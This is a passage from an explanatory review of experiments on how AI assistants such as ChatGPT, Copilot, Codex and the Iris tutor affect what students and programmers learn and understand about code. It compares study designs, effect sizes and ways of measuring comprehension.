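Participants with AI seem to have noticed that they were missing something. They gave lower ratings than the other group for how much they had learned, and some wrote afterwards that they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention to how Trio works.

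### Students who learned more with ChatGPT

Contractor and Reyes ran their experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student received a short introductory text and had up to 35 minutes to learn about one of three topics (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. A randomly chosen group could also use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account open. The others could use the web but not AI. Two proctors watched each room.

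The students then answered five multiple-choice questions without any help. Those who hadn't been allowed to use AI averaged 56.3%, and those who had scored 7.2 percentage points higher, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations (comparable to Cohen's d). On a surprise ten-question test about a week later, the AI group was still ahead by 3.9 percentage points, or 0.21 standard deviations. They also wrote somewhat better essays in that session, without AI.

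The gains on the later test (p = 0.068) and the later essays (p = 0.083) narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. Despite the proctors, students in the AI group broke the rules more often on the first test, and leaving out everyone who admitted it reduces the effect on that test from 0.28 to 0.15. But nobody seems to have broken the rules a week later, so cheating can't explain the advantage on the later test.

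About 30% of the students who were allowed to use AI didn't use the account. The averages include them, so the effect on those who did use AI was probably larger. Contractor and Reyes estimate it at 0.41 standard deviations on the first test.

### Why one group lost and the other gained

The experiments differed in so many ways that their results don't contradict each other.

| | Shen and Tamkin | Contractor and Reyes |
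|---|---|---|
| Participants | 52 programmers | 211 undergraduates |
| What they learned | How to use a Python library | Facts and concepts about a technology |
| What they produced | Working code for two tasks | An essay |
| Time | Up to 35 minutes, as fast as possible | Up to 35 minutes, with no benefit from leaving early |
| Payment | 150 US dollars, whatever their score | Attendance fee, plus lottery tickets for correct answers and good essays |
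| Unaided tests | Debugging, code reading and concepts, straight afterwards | Multiple choice straight afterwards, then multiple choice and an essay a week later |
| Effect of AI on test scores | −0.74 | +0.28, then +0.21 |

The most important difference may be what AI allowed people to skip. For the Trio participants, writing and fixing code was the main way to practise what the quiz tested. The students were tested on a technology they could learn about by reading as well as by writing. Those with AI spent a smaller share of their time on writing and a larger share on reading and searching. Many asked ChatGPT to explain concepts, which could help them answer questions about those concepts.

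Time probably mattered too. Trio participants who finished early were doing what the instructions asked, but the students had to stay for most of the hour, and both groups spent about 33 minutes on average learning and writing. Contractor and Reyes therefore measured how much students learn in a fixed amount of time. They warn that students outside the laboratory may use AI to spend less time on their work, and so could learn less overall.

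The incentives to learn also differed. According to Anthropic, the Trio participants knew that a quiz would follow, but they earned nothing extra for a good score. The students could win one of 30 prizes of $100, and each correct answer improved their chances. The prizes were worth only about $14 per student on average, so they may not have had much influence.

Nobody has tested these explanations separately. It would help to repeat the Trio experiment with a fixed amount of time and a payment for each correct quiz answer. If AI users still learned less, the task itself would be the more likely reason.

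Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments in which students learned with or without AI and then took a test unaided. On average, students who had learned with AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). But most of these experiments covered other subjects, such as mathematics, medicine and languages. They included only experiments with students, which ruled out the Trio experiment and its large loss. The pooled result is a reason to doubt that AI generally prevents learning, but it provides little evidence about professional programmers.

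### Beginners and code generators

Before most programmers had a chatbot, researchers were already asking whether AI would stop people from learning to program. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023) taught Python to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 over three weeks. About half could use Codex, an early OpenAI model that turned a description into code but didn't explain the code in this experiment.

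The learners worked through up to 45 pairs of exercises. In each pair, they first wrote a program, which one group did with Codex, and then changed a working program without it. The Codex group scored 80% on the writing exercises, compared with 44% for the other group. They did no worse when changing programs, scoring 66% compared with 58%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The day after the training, the groups took a test without Codex or the Python documentation and scored almost the same on writing code (61% and 63%). A week later, the Codex group scored higher on writing code (59% vs. 50%), changing code (47% vs. 35%) and multiple-choice questions (44% vs. 35%). The experiment found no sign of harm, but none of these differences was statistically significant, so it didn't establish a benefit either.

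Among learners who had done well on an earlier test of basic programming concepts, those with Codex scored more than 20 percentage points higher on each of the three parts of the later test (p-values between 0.011 and 0.015). Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest that these learners already understood ideas such as loops and could use the generated code to see how to express them in Python. The idea is interesting, but the evidence for it isn't strong, because they made the same three comparisons for the weaker learners, and a Bonferroni correction for six comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0083.

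The exercises may have protected these beginners from the worst effects of relying on AI. Learners submitted Codex's code unchanged in about half of the exercises where they used it, but each time they had to work on a program by hand afterward, and instructors explained any mistakes. The Trio participants had no such practice or feedback. The result therefore supports giving beginners a code generator along with regular practice without it, not the generator alone.

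Later experiments on programming have had mixed results. Contractor and Reyes describe two by Lehmann and colleagues in which university students who practised Python with ChatGPT scored somewhat higher when later tested without it, though neither gain was statistically significant. In an experiment by Bassner and colleagues, students with AI did better on a Java exercise but learned no more than students without it.

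Bergh and Vassar found the clearest loss of understanding among students. In their study, 55 first-year computer science students wrote three functions in C with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the programming, compared with 69% for the web search group. Both groups then answered ten open questions about the tasks without seeing their code. The ChatGPT group scored 41% and the web search group 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%, so the ChatGPT group had learned less rather than forgotten faster.

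This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Codex experiment, in which Kazemitabaar and colleagues mostly had learners write and change programs. Bergh and Vassar's questions covered both general programming concepts and details of the students' own solutions, so a low score could mean that a student had learned less about C or just remembered less of their own code.

All of these tests came soon after the learning. *It's Complicated* (2026), a study of AI feedback in a programming course, cites a review of AI personalization in computer science education in which most studies covered a single semester. It is still unclear what students retain for longer or can apply to new problems.

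### Randomizing access is not the same as randomizing use

In experiments by Shen and Tamkin and by Contractor and Reyes, people who asked AI for explanations tended to do better later than people who had it do the work. The researchers chose only who could use AI, and the participants chose how to use it, so these results don't show that asking for explanations caused the improvement.

People who choose different ways of using AI may differ in other ways too. In the essay experiment, the seven students who used ChatGPT purely to do the work for them had answered 43% of the questions correctly before they started learning, compared with 27% for the 46 students who used it purely to help them understand or improve their own work. The groups also depend on who sorts the students. A research assistant put seven students in the first group, while a language model that read the same conversations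 put 18 there.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, explains what a study needs to support a stronger conclusion, and separates the kind of help a system is set up to give from the share of the thinking a person does. An assistant might give answers, offer hints, or comment on the person's own attempt. The person might then plan, write, check and correct the work, or leave some of this to the assistant. The setup influences what people do but doesn't determine it, since a person can follow hints without thinking or check a finished answer line by line.

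To find out whether people learn Trio better from explanations than from finished code, a researcher would have to give every participant the same model and randomly assign whether it writes the code or only explains. Everyone would then take the same test unaided, preferably again after a delay and with some unfamiliar problems. A difference in scores would show that the assistant's setup had changed what people learned, which an experiment that gave half of the participants a chatbot and the other half nothing couldn't show.

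Even this wouldn't prove that the participants learned more because they did more of the thinking. The researcher would also need to record what they did and vary it while keeping the assistant the same, for instance by asking a random half to predict what the code will do before running it. Comparing people who happened to think more with those who thought less would have the same problem as the path model for zic-zac-zoe, where skill could affect both what people did and how they scored later.

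Fan describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues that randomized the kind of help given to about a thousand school students learning mathematics. Students with plain GPT-4 solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. A third group used GPT-4 with instructions to give hints rather than solutions. They did even better on the practice problems, and the researchers detected no loss on the exam. Both AI groups used the same model, so the difference between them comes from the instructions, not from access to AI.

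Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly steered people towards different ways of using the same AI tool. In four of them, people steered towards doing more of the work themselves did better on later tests. In one of the two exceptions, a programming experiment by Bassner and colleagues, students learned no more from a tutor designed to guide them than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the other, by Franco and colleagues, written advice on how to learn with ChatGPT made students paste in fewer questions, but their exam scores didn't improve.

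More broadly, Fan worries that records of how people use AI can't show whether they are learning. AI companies have data on millions of conversations, which show what people ask for and what they get, but not what they can do afterwards without help. Experiments measure this, but only for small numbers of people in particular settings. Fan calls this the stock-formation gap, because the records mainly show people using skills they already have (the stock) rather than acquiring new ones (formation). A person can be skilled in one area while still acquiring skill in another, like an experienced Python developer who is new to Trio.

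To close the gap, Fan proposes linking people's AI conversations, with their consent, to tests they take without AI, and running experiments that randomize the kind of help they get. Effects may be much smaller in ordinary coursework than in the laboratory, so Fan suggests planning for effect sizes of 0.1 to 0.2. As a rule of thumb, a comparison of two groups needs about 16 / d² people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, or about 400 per group for an effect of 0.2 and 1,600 for an effect of 0.1. By the same rule, the Trio experiment, with 26 people per group, could reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 or more.

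## Two experiments with programming students

Two of the experiments mentioned above, by Bassner and colleagues in Munich and by Bergh and Vassar in Sydney, tested whether students learn less from a programming exercise when they use ChatGPT. The participants in both were taking an introductory programming course or had recently taken one. In both experiments, those with ChatGPT did much better on the exercise, but only those in Sydney then did worse on a test.

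### Hints, full answers or no AI

The Munich experiment also tested Iris, a tutor designed to give hints without revealing solutions, which Bassner, Frankford and Krusche developed at the Technical University of Munich. Their paper *Iris* (2024) proposed comparing the tutor with a general-purpose chatbot and with no AI. A first attempt with 33 students found no significant differences in performance or learning, which isn't surprising with about 11 people per group. *Less stress, better scores, same learning* (2026), by Bassner, Lenk-Ostendorf and colleagues, reported the large experiment that followed.

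Iris runs inside the university's exercise platform, so it can read the task, the student's code and the test results without copying and pasting. The Technical University of Munich's *An AI-driven virtual tutor for computer science education* describes four levels of help. Iris might first suggest looking at what a loop does with an empty list, then ask what value a variable has after the first pass. If the student is still stuck, it comments on the general approach and, as a last resort, gives an example from a different problem. Before sending each reply, Iris checks that it doesn't give away the solution.

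Students had 90 minutes to write a Java program that adds up numbers using several threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. Threads can interfere with one another. If two threads both read a running total of 10 before either changes it, the one adding 5 will write 15 and the one adding 7 will write 17, so the program loses one of the additions and never reaches 22. This error, called a race condition, is difficult for beginners because it depends on timing, so the same program may work nine times and fail the tenth.

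These are the averages from the Iris documentation's *Study Results*:

| | ChatGPT | Iris | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 88 | 91 | 96 |
| Exercise score | 71.8% | 57.5% | 29.9% |
| Frustration | 3.13 | 3.21 | 4.09 |
| Intrinsic motivation | 2.64 | 2.82 | 2.42 |

Students who used ChatGPT or Iris had much higher exercise scores than students who worked without AI, with effect sizes of 1.10 for ChatGPT and 0.76 for Iris. ChatGPT users scored higher than Iris users (d = 0.38, p = 0.031).

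The students took a knowledge test before and after the exercise, as well as a code comprehension test. All three groups improved on the knowledge test, but they didn't differ significantly in knowledge (p = 0.311) or comprehension (p = 0.136). Contractor and Reyes calculated that students with Iris or ChatGPT gained almost as much knowledge as students without AI (0.07 and 0.01 standard deviations less, respectively).

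This is better evidence that learning stayed level than the small Copilot and ChatGPT experiments could provide. By the rule of thumb applied to the Trio experiment, an experiment with groups of about 90 can reliably detect effects of about 0.42 or more, so this one could have missed a modest loss in learning but probably not a large one.

The main weakness is that the researchers used what they call quality filters to remove 177 of the 452 students (39%) after random assignment. If the filters removed more weak students from one group than from another, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable. The similar sizes of the final groups don't rule this out, and measuring each student's improvement only partly corrects for differences in what they knew beforehand.

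### Why didn't the hints help?

Iris users had to do more of the work themselves than ChatGPT users, and their exercise scores were lower. They didn't learn more than ChatGPT users, although they should have if doing the work teaches people.

One reason may be that there was no loss for the hints to prevent, since Munich students with unrestricted ChatGPT learned about as much as students without AI. In the mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues, plain GPT-4 did cause a loss, and hints avoided most or all of it. The Munich result is therefore evidence against the idea that hints teach more than working alone, but it provides little evidence about whether hints protect students in situations where a chatbot does harm.

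Hints also don't guarantee that a student thinks. *Knowledge Markers* (Mayr, 2026) describes an experiment by Sankaranarayanan that restricted the student as well as the assistant. Novices worked without AI, with free use of AI, or with AI they could use only after explaining what they intended to do. They then had to find and fix a race condition without AI. In the group that had worked without AI, 18 of 26 succeeded, compared with 16 of 26 who had to explain their plans and six of 26 who had used AI freely. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the two AI groups only about 1% of the time. Having to explain a plan may therefore protect students more than receiving hints does. But that test measured code repair, so it isn't directly comparable with the knowledge test in Munich.

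A single 90-minute session may also be too short for a tutor to make a difference. Both AI groups were much less frustrated than the group without AI (d = −0.87 for ChatGPT and −0.81 for Iris), and *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (Technical University of Munich, 2026) reports that their cognitive load, the demand on their working memory, was lower too. Less frustrated students might practise more over a semester and so learn more. The AI groups also learned as much as the others with less strain, which is a benefit in itself.

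### A trap without a measured cost

The researchers emphasize that only Iris significantly increased intrinsic motivation compared with having no AI (d = 0.55). ChatGPT's effect was 0.32 and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.076). The direct comparison between Iris and ChatGPT gives a difference of only 0.25, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.234), so these results don't show that Iris motivates students more than ChatGPT does. *Pedagogical Approach*, a guide for instructors in the Iris documentation, wrongly presents the 0.55 as the advantage over ChatGPT.

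Students found ChatGPT easier to use than Iris (4.36 compared with 3.97) and more helpful for solving problems in the exercise (4.08 compared with 3.49). The researchers call this a "comfort trap", because students preferred a tool that didn't teach them more. But Iris didn't teach them more either, so ChatGPT users didn't learn measurably less than Iris users. The test scores therefore don't support the university's summary, which associates unrestricted AI with "less learning", or the guide's claim to instructors that scaffolding "leads to better learning outcomes".

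Exercise scores varied slightly more with ChatGPT (a standard deviation of 40 points) than with Iris (37), so they don't support the documentation's interpretation that ChatGPT compressed performance towards the top while Iris preserved differences between students. With an average of 72 on a scale from 0 to 100, a standard deviation of 40 is close to the maximum of 45, which would occur if every ChatGPT user had scored either 0 or 100. Many students therefore probably got nearly everything right with ChatGPT, but a sizeable minority must have done very badly. This unevenness would fit what Prather and colleagues reported about beginners in 2024.

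### Three functions in C

Bergh and Vassar, at the University of New South Wales, set easier exercises. Their students had 30 minutes for three tasks in C, each a short program with one unfinished function. The instructions explained what the function receives and returns, showed sample output and set limits such as the maximum length of the input. Each task was harder than the last, and automated tests awarded up to five points for each, including points for handling unusual inputs. One group could paste the instructions and the unfinished code into ChatGPT, which used GPT-4.5. The comparison group could use Google with its AI features switched off.

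| | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 29 | 26 |
| Average minutes on tasks 1, 2 and 3 | 4.0, 6.4, 5.9 | 3.9, 8.8, 11.4 |
| Mental effort on tasks 1, 2 and 3 (out of 9) | 2.9, 3.9, 4.0 | 2.9, 5.2, 5.2 |
| Accurately recalled a line of their code straight afterwards | 48% | 85% |
| Accurately recalled a line 48 hours later | 45% | 65% |
| Share of the code that felt like their own | 44.6% | 80.8% |

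One student in the ChatGPT group tried to make it act like Iris by asking for questions and hints instead of solutions. The conversation kept repeating itself, ChatGPT contradicted itself, and the student ran out of time on the second task. The researchers left this student out of the analysis, along with two from the other group who had tried to use Google like a chatbot and also never reached the third task.

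Students took the same retention test straight after the tasks and again 48 hours later. Some of its ten questions were general, and others were about the student's own solutions, such as how they handled particular unusual inputs. Three markers, who didn't know which group a student was in, gave each answer up to two points, and their scores agreed closely. Students knew from the recruitment advertisement that there would be a follow-up, and they took it online, so they could have looked things up or discussed the questions beforehand. However, the average scores barely changed between the two tests.

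The ChatGPT group scored 12 percentage points lower immediately after submitting their code (effect size 0.71, p = 0.010) and 13 points lower two days later (effect size 0.77, p = 0.005). The first question asked students to write down a line of their own code, which tests memory more than understanding. In the immediate test, seven of the 29 ChatGPT users couldn't recall any line, compared with one of the 26 other students. But the published counts imply that this question accounts for only about three of the 12 percentage points, so the ChatGPT group must also have done worse on the other nine questions.

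### Less effort

After each task, students rated its difficulty and their mental effort from 1 to 9. Both groups found the later tasks harder, and their difficulty ratings didn't diverge significantly. But effort ratings rose by more than two points without AI and only about one with ChatGPT, a difference that remains just significant after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.047). ChatGPT users seem to have noticed the problems getting harder without having to try much harder themselves.

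Bergh and Vassar also used an eye tracker and a sensor on the upper arm to look for physical signs of effort. Pupils tend to widen when people think hard, and the variation in time between heartbeats can change too. There was no significant difference between the two groups in how these signs changed over time.

This doesn't contradict the ratings, because the physical measurements were poor. Only about a third of the heart recordings were usable. The pupil measurements were more complete, but the researchers compared them with a typing exercise that many students found as demanding as the first task. In both groups, pupils were also narrower during the later tasks than during the first. The students' own ratings are therefore the best evidence of effort in this experiment.

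Lower effort was associated with lower retention in Sydney but not in Munich, so lower effort alone is an unreliable sign that someone is failing to learn. Effort can go into working out how a program behaves or into finding a missing bracket.

### Whose code is it?

Bergh and Vassar use "ownership" to mean a feeling, whereas Martin-Lopez and colleagues use it to mean correct answers. Bergh and Vassar measured it in several ways, most directly by asking students what percentage of the code was theirs. Students also responded to statements such as "This is MY code", and their average agreement was 2.9 out of 5 with ChatGPT and 4.3 without it.

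The researchers also asked students who they would credit if they published the code. Half of the web search group would have named only themselves, compared with two of the 29 ChatGPT users. Eleven of the 29 would have credited ChatGPT as an equal developer or the main one. Nobody in the web search group would have given Google that much credit.

The average was 44.6%, but students varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 points. Bergh and Vassar noticed that 15 of the ChatGPT users pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the solution, while the other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. The second group had good reason to consider most of the code theirs. The average may therefore describe few individual students.

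A student who says that pasted code isn't theirs is right. Low ownership isn't harmful in itself, and the experiment doesn't show that it caused students to remember less. Bergh and Vassar sensibly treat low ownership and low retention as two signs that students were less involved in producing the code. Low ownership could still matter later if people take less care of code they don't regard as their own, but the experiment didn't test that.

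### Why the results differ

The timing of the tests explains little. Bergh and Vassar gave their second test two days later, while the Munich researchers didn't follow up with students. But the Sydney groups already differed on the first test, and the gap didn't grow significantly afterwards.

Sample size may explain part of the difference, even though the smaller experiment is the one that found a loss. In Sydney, ChatGPT lowered scores by an estimated 0.7 standard deviations, but with fewer than 30 students per group, the true loss could be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 1.3. The Munich experiment would almost certainly have detected a loss of 0.7, but it could easily have missed one of about 0.2, so a loss that small would be compatible with both experiments.

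The different questions are a more likely explanation. Students in Munich took a knowledge test before and after the exercise, so it was presumably about programming concepts and not the code they were going to write. In Sydney, some of the questions were about the code students had written, and they had to answer from memory. The ChatGPT users may have known as much about C as the others but remembered less of their own code. The experiment with planted errors by Oertel and colleagues supports this explanation, since participants found more errors in their handwritten code mainly because they remembered more of it.

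The difficulty of the exercise probably mattered too. People can learn from writing a program by hand only if they can write a reasonable amount of it. In Sydney, students without AI earned 69% of the points, so most of them worked out a good part of the solutions. In Munich, students without AI averaged 30%. Many may have spent much of the 90 minutes stuck, without necessarily learning much about threads. The Munich students with AI did less of the work themselves but had a better chance of seeing a working solution or getting a useful hint, and these effects could have cancelled out.

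This depends on what students already knew as well as on the task. Of the 55 Sydney students, 53 had no more than a year of experience with C, but the tasks suited their level. Prior programming experience had no significant relationship with retention, so differences in experience between the groups don't seem to explain the loss. But Bergh and Vassar didn't test what students knew beforehand, so they can't say how much anyone learned during the session. A student who scored 50% might have known most of those answers already.

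Finally, the Sydney students spent a total of about 16 minutes on the tasks with ChatGPT and 24 without it, so they may have remembered less because they spent a third less time with the code. Bergh and Vassar chose not to adjust for this, because ChatGPT itself shortened the time, and adjusting would have created the same problem as in the path model for zic-zac-zoe. Their result shows what happens when students can stop as soon as they have an answer. In the essay experiment by Contractor and Reyes, where both groups spent about the same time learning and writing, students with AI learned more.

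Scoring the general questions in the Sydney test separately from those about students' own solutions would help decide between these explanations. If ChatGPT users did worse only on questions about their own code, both experiments would indicate that using it for one exercise doesn't reduce what students know about programming. If they also did worse on the general questions, the easier tasks or the shorter working time would be a better explanation.

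## How understanding was measured and what the measures can show

The Munich and Sydney experiments may have produced conflicting results partly because students answered different kinds of questions. The field has no standard test of how well someone understands code, and experiments with AI assistants have used at least seven kinds. A person can do well on any of them for reasons other than understanding.

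### Before AI assistants

*40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) reviewed 95 experiments from 1979 to 2019. In 77 of them, participants had to provide information about code, most often by answering questions (33 experiments), working out a program's output (26) or summarizing the code (22). Participants had to find a bug in only seven experiments and extend the code in only three.

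The code nearly always came from somebody else, usually the researchers or an open-source project. Oertel and colleagues looked through the 95 experiments and found none that measured how well participants understood their own code. The closest is a field study by Sedano, in which participants brought code they had written. But in Sedano's method, as *code readability process* (2011) describes it, another developer reads the code so that its author can see what is confusing, which tests the code more than the author.

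Researchers had little reason to question programmers about their own code while they could assume that people understand what they write, but some teachers already doubted this. In *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically*, Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva (2021) pointed out that a student can get a program to work by copying a template, by trial and error or by plagiarism. They proposed that once a program passes its tests, a computer should ask the student questions about it, which they call "questions about learners' code".

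The questions can cover a program's text, its execution or its purpose. Questions about the `shipping` function might include which words are variable names (text), what the function returns for a non-member's order of 80 (execution) and why the condition is there (purpose).

In *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021) asked students in an online introductory course about small programs they had just submitted. A third of the students struggled to explain them. Correct answers were more closely related to success in the course, and to staying in it, than correct programs were. *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024) describes later research in which students starting their second programming course got simple questions about their own code wrong about as often as complete beginners did.

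Before ChatGPT existed, people were already submitting working code they couldn't explain. A low comprehension score from someone who used AI therefore means little unless we know how similar people score without it.

### What else can produce a good score?

| Test | What it tests most directly | What else can raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about a code base | Knowing where things are and how the application behaves | Guessing, general skill, clues in the task instructions |
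| Questions generated from a person's own code | Knowing what one's program contains and does | Memory of the wording, general skill, an easier set of questions |
| Open explanation or sketch | Explaining how parts work together | Knowledge of similar programs, writing ability, a generous marker |
| Finding mutations | Noticing where code doesn't do what it should | Memory of the original, debugging skill |
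| Extension task | Using one's understanding to make a change | Better starting code, general skill |
| Delayed quiz | What a person retains | Looking things up or practising in the meantime |
| Self-rating | How well a person feels they understand | Confidence, a program that works |

Guessing is the easiest of these problems to deal with. In the mutation experiment, participants rarely marked a correct line as wrong. They did so in three of 127 markings in handwritten code and four of 116 in generated code, compared with 17 of 134 in code they had never seen. For zic-zac-zoe, Balepur and colleagues had two students answer 12 questions without seeing the code behind them. The students got 38% right, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the answer options contained no obvious clues.

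The task of recognizing one's own code could still have favored chatbot users. Students had to tell their own snippet from a version altered by a language model. Chatbot users had mostly typed their snippets themselves, while agent users were comparing two pieces of model-written code. The model was instructed to match the student's style, so any advantage was probably small.

Comprehension tests rely more on memory when people can't see the code. The Sydney students had to answer from memory. Participants in the experiment by Martin-Lopez and colleagues could look at their programs, and the zic-zac-zoe questions about purpose displayed the relevant snippet. Participants scored lower with AI on both tests where they could see the code, which memory alone can't easily explain.

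General programming skill affects results on almost every test. In the mutation experiment, each extra point of self-rated proficiency, on a five-point scale, was associated with 37% less time per mutation, a bigger difference than the 22% between handwritten and generated code. Skill doesn't necessarily bias the comparison, but a test that mostly measures skill will tend to show no difference, because an hour with an assistant can't change someone's skill much. The zic-zac-zoe questions about the effect of a change may have had this problem.

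Extension tasks are the closest to what programmers need their understanding for, but they are poor tests of it on their own. The agent users in zic-zac-zoe started from better code. Everyone also had the snippet-only chatbot during the 20-minute extension, so nobody worked entirely without AI. Researchers could give all participants the same code to extend, but then most would be extending someone else's program.

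The timing of a test also affects what it can show. Fan distinguishes performance during practice from learning, which has to last after a delay and under different conditions. Nearly all the tests of how well people understood particular code took place in the same session, except the Sydney test, which was given after 48 hours. Fan also describes an experiment by Barcaui with a longer delay, in which 120 people took a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in traditional ways.

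Self-ratings are easy to collect, and in both the mutation and zic-zac-zoe experiments they agreed moderately well with measured understanding. They can't replace a test, though, because people who have misunderstood something often don't know it. Researchers have mostly recognized this, and only two of the 95 older experiments asked participants to rate their own understanding.

### Who marks the answers?

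A person has to judge explanations, whereas software can mark multiple-choice answers. *Automatically Generating Questions About Scratch Programs* (2025) presents a tool for questioning learners about programs in Scratch, a programming language for beginners, but people still have to mark the free-text answers.

In the Copilot experiment, an answer to the open question got three points if it correctly covered every part of the question, two if it missed a minor detail, and one if it showed some relevant knowledge but had a significant error or gap. Qiao and colleagues measured the agreement between their two markers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.95 for the answers without Copilot and 0.86 for those with it.

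Balepur and colleagues used a language model to score the zic-zac-zoe games, so they had to check its scoring. Two of the researchers scored 20 games by hand and agreed on 98% of the rules. The model's agreement with one of them was 0.96 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is very good, but the scores measure how much of the game worked, not how well the student understood its code.

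High agreement between markers shows only that they apply the same standard, and they can agree perfectly about answers to a question that doesn't test understanding. Wyrich and colleagues found that some researchers openly doubted whether correct answers and time taken were adequate measures of comprehension. That doubt is no easier to settle now that programmers use AI assistants.

### The experiments side by side

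In this table, "level" means that the researchers detected no difference.

| Experiment | Participants | Assistant | Compared with | Test of understanding or skill | Performance with AI | Understanding or skill with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and colleagues | 15 graduate students | Copilot (chatbot and autocomplete) | Same people without it | Questions about an existing application | Up | Level |
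| Alakmeh and colleagues | 21 students with work experience | ChatGPT | Web only | Questions and sketches of an existing application | Level | Level |
| Anderson and colleagues | 10 students with work experience | ChatGPT and web | Web only | Questions and a sketch of an existing application | Level | Level |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 students | Coding agent | Snippet-only chatbot | Questions about own code, extension task | Up | Down on questions, level on extension |
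| Oertel and colleagues | 35 students, academics and professionals | Chatbot | Same people without it | Mutations in own code | Up (faster) | Down |
| Martin-Lopez and colleagues | 69 students, researchers and professionals | Copilot and other AI tools | Same people without them | Questions about own code | Up | Down |
| Bergh and Vassar | 55 first-year students | ChatGPT | Web search | Open questions on C and own code, repeated after 48 hours | Up | Down |
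| Bassner and colleagues | 275 students | ChatGPT or Iris | No AI | Knowledge and code comprehension tests | Up | Level |
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 | Codex | No Codex | Tests a day and a week later | Up | Level |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | Chatbot | Web only | Quiz on a new library | Level | Down |

The results differed with what the questions were about. All four experiments that asked people about code they had just produced found a loss of understanding, while the three that asked about an existing application found no clear difference.

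One possible reason is that people who write a program by hand get to know it better than people who have AI write it. In the Copilot experiment, most of the questions were about code that none of the students had written, so those working by hand had no such advantage. If this is right, using AI leaves people less familiar with new code but makes little difference to what they learn about the existing code around it.

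The other possible reason is sample size. The experiments on existing applications had 10, 15 and 21 participants, while those on people's own code had between 35 and 69. The smaller experiments may have been too small to detect a loss of understanding. An experiment could test which explanation is better by having about 100 people change an existing application and answer separate sets of questions about the old code and the new.

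### What "no significant difference" means

The Copilot experiment could have missed a real effect. Students scored an average of 0.59 points lower (out of 15) with Copilot, with eight doing worse and seven doing better. The standard deviations of the scores were 2.82 and 3.25, much larger than the difference in averages.

What matters is how much the change from one test to the other varied between students. This depends on how strongly a student's two scores are correlated. A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable assumption, since students who do well on one test will tend to do well on the other. The standard deviation of the changes is then

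√(2.82² + 3.25² − 2 × 0.5 × 2.82 × 3.25) ≈ 3.06.

Dividing by the square root of the number of students gives the standard error, or the typical error in the average change:

3.06 / √15 ≈ 0.79.

With 15 people, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.145 standard errors in each direction:

−0.59 ± 2.145 × 0.79, or about −2.3 to +1.1.

The Copilot experiment's data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.3 points out of 15 to a gain of 1.1 points, or from a loss of about 0.75 standard deviations to a gain of about 0.36. The loss in Sydney, about 0.7 standard deviations, falls within that range, so the two results don't contradict each other, even though only the Sydney study found a significant loss.

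The assumed correlation affects the width of the interval but not the conclusion. The interval would run from −1.7 to +0.5 with a correlation of 0.8, and it would run from −3.0 to +1.8 with no correlation.

"No significant difference" here means that zero is one of the values that fit the data, not that it is the true or most likely value. The observed loss of 0.59 points fits best, and a loss of one point fits better than a gain of one point.

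Showing that understanding stayed the same takes a different kind of test. Researchers have to decide what difference would be too small to matter, such as one point out of 15, and then show that the true difference is probably smaller than that. If scores varied as much as they did here, researchers would need about 80 students to have an 80% chance of showing this, even if Copilot made no difference. Experiments this size are uncommon in research on AI and learning. Fan cites a review of 56 studies in which only 21% had enough participants by the usual minimum standard.

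The interval also covers only chance, not any bias from Copilot always coming second.

### Short tasks, mostly students

Most participants spent between a few minutes and about an hour on a task, and few had any reason to expect to see the code again. Programmers at work return to the same code for months, fixing it when it breaks and answering colleagues' questions about it. One student in the Copilot experiment thought that understanding a code base "comes after working with it for a bit". If so, a loss of understanding measured after half an hour might shrink as people keep using the code. It might also grow if they build new features on top of ones they never understood.

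The tasks also came with clear requirements and often with tests, which Qiao and colleagues suggest may have let people finish without understanding much. At work, people often have to find out how a system behaves before they can say what a new feature should do, and an assistant doesn't entirely remove that need. But a large system also has more side effects that no test covers, so there is more to misunderstand.

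Experiments in this field have long relied on students. Just over half of the 95 that Wyrich and colleagues reviewed had only students as participants, and fewer than one in ten had only professionals. Researchers often listed this as a limitation without explaining why professionals would be different. With AI assistants, professionals could plausibly understand the code better or worse than students. They can recognize common patterns in generated code faster and may have to maintain it, but they may also be more confident that a quick look is enough. The little evidence there is doesn't suggest that professionals are immune, since most of the people who learned less about Trio with AI were professional or freelance developers.

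Comparison groups without AI are becoming less realistic. Balepur and colleagues gave their comparison group a restricted chatbot, partly because it is difficult to keep people from using AI when they are assigned to work without it. Many programmers no longer choose between AI and no AI, so comparing different ways of using it would be more useful to them.

### Would stronger agents make the gap larger?

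The models in these experiments are all much less capable than those of late 2026, and several often needed help. A current agent could probably finish any of these programming tasks from the written instructions.

Stronger coding agents could easily reduce developers' understanding of the code. Oertel and colleagues note that a model that makes fewer mistakes would need less intervention from developers, which could leave them understanding less. Stronger agents also produce more code in the same time. Someone who spends ten minutes reading will understand a smaller share of 2,000 lines than of 100, even if they read just as carefully.

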